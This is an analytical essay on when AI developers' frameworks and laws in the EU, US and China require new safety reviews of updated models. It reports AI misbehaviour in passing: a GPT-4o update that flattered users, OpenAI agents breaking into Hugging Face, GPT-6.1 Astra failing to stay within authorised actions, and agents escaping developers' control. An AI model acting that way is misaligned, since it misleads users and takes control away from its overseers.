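Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a new comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. This meant either an improvement on tests in risky subjects equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other enhancements. Anthropic counted enhancements in months because it had no good way to measure how much they added.

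Until October 2024, the interval was three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. It argues that the extra days improved the tests and that a six-month interval would avoid rushed work. This is plausible, but the company did extend the interval from three months to six after missing its own deadline.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July no longer uses a multiple. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months.

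| Date of Anthropic's policy | Improvement that prompts an assessment | Time limit | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A fourfold jump in effective compute | Three months | Pause training or delay release |
| May 2025 | A fourfold jump since the last comprehensive assessment | Six months | Find an interim measure or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable models |
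| July 2026 | A "significantly more capable" model | A report every three to six months | Delay in certain competitive situations, and consider it in others |

Neither of the 2026 triggers clearly covers a discovery about a model that has already been released. Suppose Anthropic found that two settings tripled a released model's score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2023 policy specified what to do if the higher score reached a threshold. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic might leave the analysis until its next Risk Report.

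Other developers' first rules also used numerical triggers for new tests. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead applies to a new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if existing safeguards don't address the resulting risk. This can include a change in how people use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, or a small update that improves the model much more than expected. OpenAI has to notice such an improvement first, so it uses quick tests that can keep up with frequent releases and periodically checks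 them with deeper ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI can also reopen an earlier assessment if new data emerges.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment before a new model's first release outside the company. It requires another for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Meta and xAI document substantial re-testing for major releases, according to Abraham and Bucknall, but that leaves open how they handle minor ones.

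In each case, people inside the company decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

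### How small updates add up

A trigger based on improvement needs a starting point. Suppose a developer requires a full review after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and releases a series of updates that each raise it by a factor of 1.3.

| Update | Compared with the last full review | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
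| 3 | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 3.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 4.8 times | 1.3 times |

A developer that measures from the last full review must do a new one at the sixth update, but a developer that measures from the previous version never has to, however capable the model becomes. After *n* updates that each multiply effective compute by *g*, the total increase is a factor of *g*^*n*. In this example, OpenAI's old twofold trigger would have required a review at the third update, and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger at the seventh.

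In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also left a safety margin by setting its warning tests to go off at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If a model had only just passed those tests, the fourfold rule would require new ones at the sixth update, when its effective compute had risen 4.8-fold. The seventh update would raise the total to 6.3-fold, exceeding the margin, so a model that missed the review at the sixth could have reached the dangerous level without new tests.

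The baseline for comparison is less certain under the 2026 policy. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document it publishes with a model's test results. If every update came with such an analysis, each would become part of the baseline for the next, and none might seem "significantly" more capable. Anthropic would still have examined each version, but a series of brief analyses, each concluding that little had changed, could miss what a comprehensive assessment would find.

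The Risk Reports limit this problem because their schedule doesn't depend on how much a model has improved. If a developer released an update every three weeks, the sixth update would arrive after 18 weeks, probably around the time of the next report. The reports must cover deployed models, so a developer can't avoid them by dividing a large improvement into small ones. But they don't necessarily stop a release, since Anthropic can deploy a model and cover it in a report months later.

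### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

A review is more useful if a bad result has consequences. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with conditional ones.

Anthropic's new commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that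 argument for their own models, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If two companies have equally capable models and one of them has weak safeguards, neither commitment would require Anthropic to delay its own model. Anthropic could still choose to delay, and it promises to "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in situations the commitments don't cover.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose some of its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

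GovAI, a research organisation, thinks that honesty about such constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. It is unsure whether the change will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the original policy had been clearly unconditional. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023.

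The original text mostly supports the commenter. It let Anthropic loosen the restrictions because of someone else's behaviour only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would also have had to consult governments. Ordinary competition between companies is a much more common reason to depart from the promise. GovAI could still be right that Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure, and changing it openly at least lets outsiders adjust their expectations.

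### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the best-documented failures of a developer's own review involved an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It wasn't dangerous in any of the ways that OpenAI's framework tracks. OpenAI explained what had happened a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

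OpenAI had tried to make the model respond better to feedback, use its memory of earlier conversations and draw on fresher data. Each change looked helpful on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

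The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also checked it for serious harms. But none of the tests that informed the release decision specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, although nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

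By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that it sends with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It could do this because it had kept that version and controlled the computers that ran it.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions instead of measurements. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

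The capability triggers would probably not have stopped this update. OpenAI's framework, revised nine days before the rollout began, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A flattering chatbot doesn't obviously fit those categories or approach that level of harm, although millions of people were using it and some may have taken bad advice. A developer that wants to catch such changes needs triggers for behaviour as well as for dangerous abilities.

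### Updates that nobody announces

Users noticed the GPT-4o update quickly because it was obvious and many of them had it. Abraham and Bucknall examined how well outsiders could follow subtler changes. They call an update silent if it materially changes what users experience and the provider doesn't disclose it. A new safety filter can therefore count as a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

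Their scorecard has 29 questions about how nine model providers identify versions, record changes, retire models and connect safety tests to the models in service. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Meta came last with 8, but its service was partly closed to outsiders during the study, so some of its practices were hard to check.

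Eight of the nine providers publish release notes, which mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in the behaviour of particular versions, and only two identify which changes matter for safety. None of the seven with a comparable consumer chatbot disclosed exactly which version was answering.

Seven providers publish numerical safety results, but the main problem is that most don't say exactly which version they tested. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking". Programmers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify whether OpenAI tested that version. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, but some of its results for dangerous abilities were the highest scores across several internal versions.

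Customers can also get a model through a hosting company, which runs it on its own computers. Of the seven hosts in the study, six met three of the four host criteria and Fireworks AI met two. A model may stay in service longer at a host or behave differently there. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it for another 143 days. Microsoft's service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's doesn't, so GPT-5 may answer differently there.

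The host Replicate already lets customers check that a version hasn't changed. It identifies each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other providers could offer something similar. For a closed service, the code would have to cover the filters and standing instructions as well as the weights, or the provider could still change the filters and instructions unnoticed.

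They propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change", each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores, a marked change in which requests the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
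| Component | A change to the standing instructions, filters, tools, routing or computing budget | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows when it has added a tool and doesn't have to predict the tool's effect. It would have covered the web tool that Anthropic gave Claude in September 2025. But this trigger requires only disclosure, so the developer would have had to re-evaluate Claude only if the tool had also set off the capability trigger.

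The GPT-4o update would be a harder case. The drift trigger might have caught it if the fixed prompts had included requests for approval of bad ideas. But OpenAI would then have had to update its documentation, which wouldn't have protected anyone that weekend. A stronger version of the proposal would require a person to examine a large drift before the update reached everyone.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, so someone would still have to choose the real ones. They also warn that providers could adjust a model to do well on the fixed tests while it changed in other ways. Rotating the tests or keeping some secret would make this harder. The triggers are also less suited to open-weight models.

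### The release decisions on Astra

OpenAI's reviews held back two models in 2026. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Its 2025 framework then required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training: the early evidence about Astra, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

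At the start of September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and began a restricted release of Astra, starting with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had therefore approved the same model with different safeguards for different users.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The name suggests a minor update to GPT-6 Astra, so a rule that required reviews only for major releases might not have covered it.

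Both decisions show that a developer can refuse or restrict a release while competitors are launching new models. They are weaker evidence that its written rules work as intended. The Hugging Face incident had already embarrassed OpenAI, which made caution easier to justify inside the company. Outsiders also don't know whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test with a set pass mark or executives made a judgement after seeing worrying results.

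### Can a company review itself?

A developer's staff know the model best and can examine it months before outsiders get access. They can also act without waiting for a new law. But the people who decide whether to release the model also benefit from releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The frameworks do little to separate the decision from those priorities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their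 commitments without a clear explanation.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with a vague framework might still test its models carefully. Cohere had the lowest score, 8%, but in Abraham and Bucknall's study it came second on points and first as a percentage of the points available to it. It apparently documents its versions fairly well but makes few firm commitments about catastrophic risk. Customers who want to know which version they are using could therefore rate Cohere much higher than regulators who want to know when it would refuse a release.

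Stelling and colleagues also want companies to account for post-training enhancements. They argue that enhancements such as better scaffolding can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model itself hasn't changed, so companies should keep checking their safeguards throughout a model's life. A trigger that applies only to new models misses these enhancements. If customers gave an old model much better scaffolding, its developer might have no new version to compare with the old one and so no reason to start a review.

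Anthropic has added several checks on its own judgement since those scores appeared. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. If a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report. The trust can also request an outside review of any report.

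Without such a request, outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers may publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days and hopes that eventually they will finish before its board and the trust review the report.

The record so far includes refusals to release models and one clear mistake. It can't show how often self-review fails, because companies rarely announce that they released a model they should have held back. The public learned about GPT-4o's sycophancy because users could see it, but a gradual increase in a model's ability to find security flaws might go unnoticed until somebody used that ability.

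Outsiders could learn more if developers recorded each time they decided an update was too small for a full review, and why. The Pentagon already requires something similar for exempt weapons. An auditor could then choose 20 of the recorded updates each year, test them against the last fully reviewed version and publish how many should have had a full review.

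## When the law requires a new review

A company can change its own safety framework, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it can't change its legal duties. Lawmakers have imposed three kinds, which people often confuse. Under a duty to publish, a developer must tell the public something about a model, such as its test results. Under a duty to assess, the developer must examine the model's risks, usually by itself. Under a duty to obtain approval, the developer can't release the model until somebody else agrees.

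If a developer has an updated model that can break into most small companies' networks, a duty to publish would let it post that result online and release the update the same afternoon. A duty to assess would require it to run the test that found this capability, and perhaps to add safeguards. An official could block the release only if the developer had a duty to obtain approval. European law relies mostly on assessment and American state law mostly on publication, while China requires something close to approval.

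### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A high-risk system might be software that ranks job applicants, or a component that stops a machine from injuring its operator. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines this as a process of demonstrating whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. These include requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

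For most high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this reliance on the manufacturer's declaration with a draft American law that would require an independent assessor.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, which reproduces the rule, the duty applies even if the current user keeps the modified system.

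The same article makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that the FDA approves those plans, while a European provider that carries out its own assessment also approves its own list of future changes.

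For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants describes monthly retraining on new applications in its first assessment and sets a limit on how far the results for men and women may diverge. A retrained version within that limit needs no new assessment. If the provider replaces the software's language model without having planned to, it probably needs a new assessment, because accuracy and bias may both change. If it starts selling the software to help managers decide whom to dismiss, it certainly needs one, because the purpose has changed.

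The high-risk duties do not bind providers yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery (originally 2 August 2027). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. A system already on sale when the duties take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives a company some reason not to change an old system.

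The same regulation creates one outside check on products built from general-purpose models. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own model and the Act requires an outside assessor, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for assessing the system before it goes on sale. The Commission delegates the work to approved testing bodies, and the company pays. This check will probably cover few products, because most high-risk uses don't require an outside assessor and the regulation leaves several categories to national authorities.

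### General-purpose models in the European Union

Under the Commission's final guidelines of July 2025, anything a developer does to its own general-purpose model after the large pre-training run, including fine-tuning after release, belongs to the life of that one model. A new version therefore does not count as a new model with a fresh set of duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the final text with an early draft, in which a developer's own modifications could create a new model.

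Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a model remains the same model unless another company significantly modifies it, and that the European Commission uses a test based on computing power to decide whether a modification is significant. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission will use them to guide enforcement.

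Under this approach, a developer doesn't have to redo all its paperwork for each monthly update. Its duties still continue after the model is on sale, because they extend to what artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* calls post-market modifications. But the law doesn't treat an update as a new starting point, so something else has to determine when the developer must reassess the risks.

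The main way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act is to follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the European Commission in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign must still evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but has to show in some other way that it has done so.

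Before release, a signatory has to carry out a full risk assessment, decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable and explain its decision in a Model Report. The signatory normally gives the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, but does not need the Office's approval or a reply before releasing the model.

The Code requires a new version of the report when the developer has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Those grounds can include:

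- further training, new tools or more computing per answer that materially change what the model can do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss
- evidence that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

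These triggers cover more than most companies' own frameworks do. The last one would apply if a developer discovered that an unchanged model was much better at hacking than its tests had shown. Anthropic has signed the Code, so in Europe it would have to act on such a discovery within a reasonable time, whatever its own policy allows. The word "materially" weakens the triggers, because the developer is the first to decide what it means.

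Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to challenge that decision. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and request stronger safeguards. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

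### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to publish information. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the National Law Review reports that the heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

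SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could use a twofold increase in effective compute as its test, another could use a list of dangerous abilities, and both might comply. But outsiders can read each company's rule and check whether the company follows it. It is also unclear whether connecting an unchanged model to a new tool counts as modifying the "model".

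The report is due before or at release. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which Goodwin explains as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would have fallen far below that threshold. California officials don't approve the report, but the state can seek civil penalties against a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

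Large developers must review the framework at least once a year, and any developer covered by the law has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The state can learn from an incident report that a released model is more dangerous than its transparency report suggested, but filing an incident report does not by itself require the developer to repeat the pre-deployment review.

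New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given the state a legal ground for objecting to a release, but it would not have created a licensing procedure. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the changes as aligning the act with many of California's provisions.

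Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026, which adds audits starting in 2028. Audits could make a vague trigger more useful. If a developer had released six updates without a new report, an auditor could ask for the reasoning behind each one, but only after the updates were already in use.

These laws may affect models far beyond the three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, since keeping a separate version for each state would be awkward. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. If so, developers in the United States will for now be expected to explain themselves when they change a model.

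### Federal testing without a veto

The U.S. government mostly reviews new models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Access after release matters because CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after it had launched. But the agreements give CAISI no power to delay a release, and a company could decide that an update is too small to count as major.

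In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that calls on developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article by two members of Congress who are promoting their own bill.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to go further on 29 September, when they signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor and a board committee could make it harder for executives to approve an update without scrutiny, but neither amounts to government approval. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress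 Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, criticises the accord as voluntary and nonbinding.

On 12 June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two models that were already in use. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Officials could cut off access because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls. But export controls are a crude substitute for a review gate, because they weren't designed around a model's test results and don't specify what evidence a developer needs to pass.

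### China's filing system

China comes closest to a general approval requirement. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine the documents and may test the model, and the provider can't lawfully launch until it completes the process.

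A technical document from 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets pass marks for the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On separate sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

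China's review gate is stronger than California's, but it mainly addresses different dangers. Much of the test concerns what the model says, including on politics, so a model could pass despite being very good at finding security flaws, or fail because of its answers about history even if it was useless to criminals. The measures also don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

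Providers don't automatically have to file again when they update a model. The 2024 document calls for them to repeat their own security assessment after an "important" update, but doesn't define "important." Rules from 2018 require a new assessment when a service adds relevant functions, when new technology substantially changes its influence on public opinion, or when its number of users grows significantly. User growth alone may therefore require a new assessment of an unchanged model. Providers must also report changes to their filed algorithm details within ten working days.

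If DeepSeek released a new version under the name "deepseek-chat", its duties would depend on how large a change officials considered it to be. Providers have a strong incentive to ask the regulator before updating a model, because the regulator both interprets the rules and can shut down the service.

### American proposals for approval and emergency orders

Several members of Congress have proposed letting the federal government stop a model. Some of their proposals would require a developer to get permission in advance, while others would let the developer proceed unless the government steps in.

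| Proposal | Approval before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Yes, for advanced systems | The Department of Energy would run the required evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, June 2026 | No | The commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No | The homeland security secretary, in certain catastrophic incidents |
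| National AI Charter Act, October 2026 | Yes, for high-risk systems | A new federal authority would manage the testing |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Not announced | The federal government, in a serious and immediate danger |

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the first of these bills, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep an advanced system off the market until it met federal safety criteria. The tests would include third-party evaluations and attempts to find vulnerabilities.

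Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is broader. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities, and every AI company would need a charter, renewable every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework rather than an introduced bill, and that it doesn't define "AI company". Because a charter covers the company, renewing it every ten years would do little to catch changes in a model that is updated every month.

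Most of the other proposals rely on emergency orders. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would combine such an order with independent audits and ongoing safety assessments. The order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems.

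Anthropic's draft sets a higher threshold for blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Every other agency would lose the power to suspend a model, which would apparently rule out a repeat of the June shutdown unless the Commerce Department went to court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

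None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were stuck. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

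The main obstacle is the president, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted. The Democrats will have 56 senators. Wiblin thinks rules on whistleblowers, incident reports and kill switches are more likely to win that much support. Compulsory approval would presumably be even harder to pass.

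The Senate and Anthropic drafts would override some state laws, while the SAFE AI Act would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier federal draft the best safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

### Should the law require approval?

Supporters of approval begin their argument with the conflict of interest inside companies. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told the Senate that the government should set binding safety standards and require independent evaluation. The coalition's letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites that summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

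One reply is that evaluators can be independent without a licensing agency. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay registered evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, which removes the most direct pressure on evaluators. But if developers could also choose their evaluator, a strict one might get few customers. A government could instead assign evaluators, which would preserve most of their independence without requiring approval.

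Independence alone doesn't stop a dangerous release, so supporters also want a power to refuse release. The Common Dreams article argues that insurance and compensation work only when someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. Defenders of emergency orders can answer that the government could step in before the harm occurred, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. This works for a model on the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight one.

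An emergency power and an approval rule also put the burden of proof on different people. Suppose an update raises a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 12% to 25%, and nobody knows how much damage this could do. Officials using an emergency power would have to show that the danger was imminent, and would probably fail. Under an approval rule, the developer would have to show that the update was safe enough, and might fail too. Since tests rarely settle the question, whether many updates are released would depend on which side had the burden of proof. An approval rule therefore makes sense only if wrongly releasing a model would usually be worse than wrongly delaying it. That is plausible for a model with new and dangerous abilities, but much less so for a routine correction.

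The best-known objection is delay. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues for compulsory transparency instead because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The delay would depend heavily on which updates needed approval. A 30-day review starting when OpenAI first announced its concerns about Astra would have delayed the release by only three days. Reviewing every small update this way would be far more disruptive, though an agency could let developers make urgent safety fixes first and explain them later.

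The objection that governments lack the capacity to do this is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal blueprint and finds that its evaluations and audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. An agency without good tests might approve a dangerous model, and its approval could make customers less careful. Fees from developers could pay for more staff, as they will for some assessments in the EU, but money can't quickly produce a reliable test for every danger. Supporters can reply that companies lack the same methods and release their models anyway. An agency could begin with computer security, where AISI's cyber ranges already give useful if imperfect evidence, and rely on disclosure for other abilities until someone works out how to test them.

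Opponents also worry that requiring approval would give foreign rivals an advantage. Chinese companies already need official clearance to serve the public at home, so the simple version of this argument is unconvincing. But China's filing system covers little about hacking or weapons, so an American review of those abilities could still slow American companies more. Among companies selling in the same country, a compulsory rule might help the careful ones. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally would be much weaker if its rivals needed approval too. The rule would still miss foreign open-weight models, because people could download them from abroad.

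The table compares the rules that apply to new and changed models with the two older gates, for weapons and for medical devices.

| Rules | What someone reviews | Change that triggers a new review | Who judges the evidence | Can anyone stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons that no exemption covers | A substantial difference that falls outside the approval | Three senior officials | Yes, the officials |
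| FDA device rules | AI medical devices | A significant change outside an approved plan | The FDA | Yes, the FDA |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | A system for a stated use | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside assessor | Sometimes in advance, where the Act requires an outside assessor; authorities can also order withdrawal |
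| EU rules and Code for models with systemic risk | The model and its risks | A material change in abilities, tools or use, or new evidence | The developer first, then the Commission if it chooses | Not in advance, but the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | A frontier model, through a published report | A "substantial" modification, as the developer interprets it | The developer | No |
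| New York and Illinois laws | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | No |
| U.S. testing agreements | Major new models | Whatever the company and CAISI agree | Government testers advise and the developer decides | Not under the agreements |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | An important update, new functions or many more users | The provider, then the regulator on filing | Yes, the regulator |

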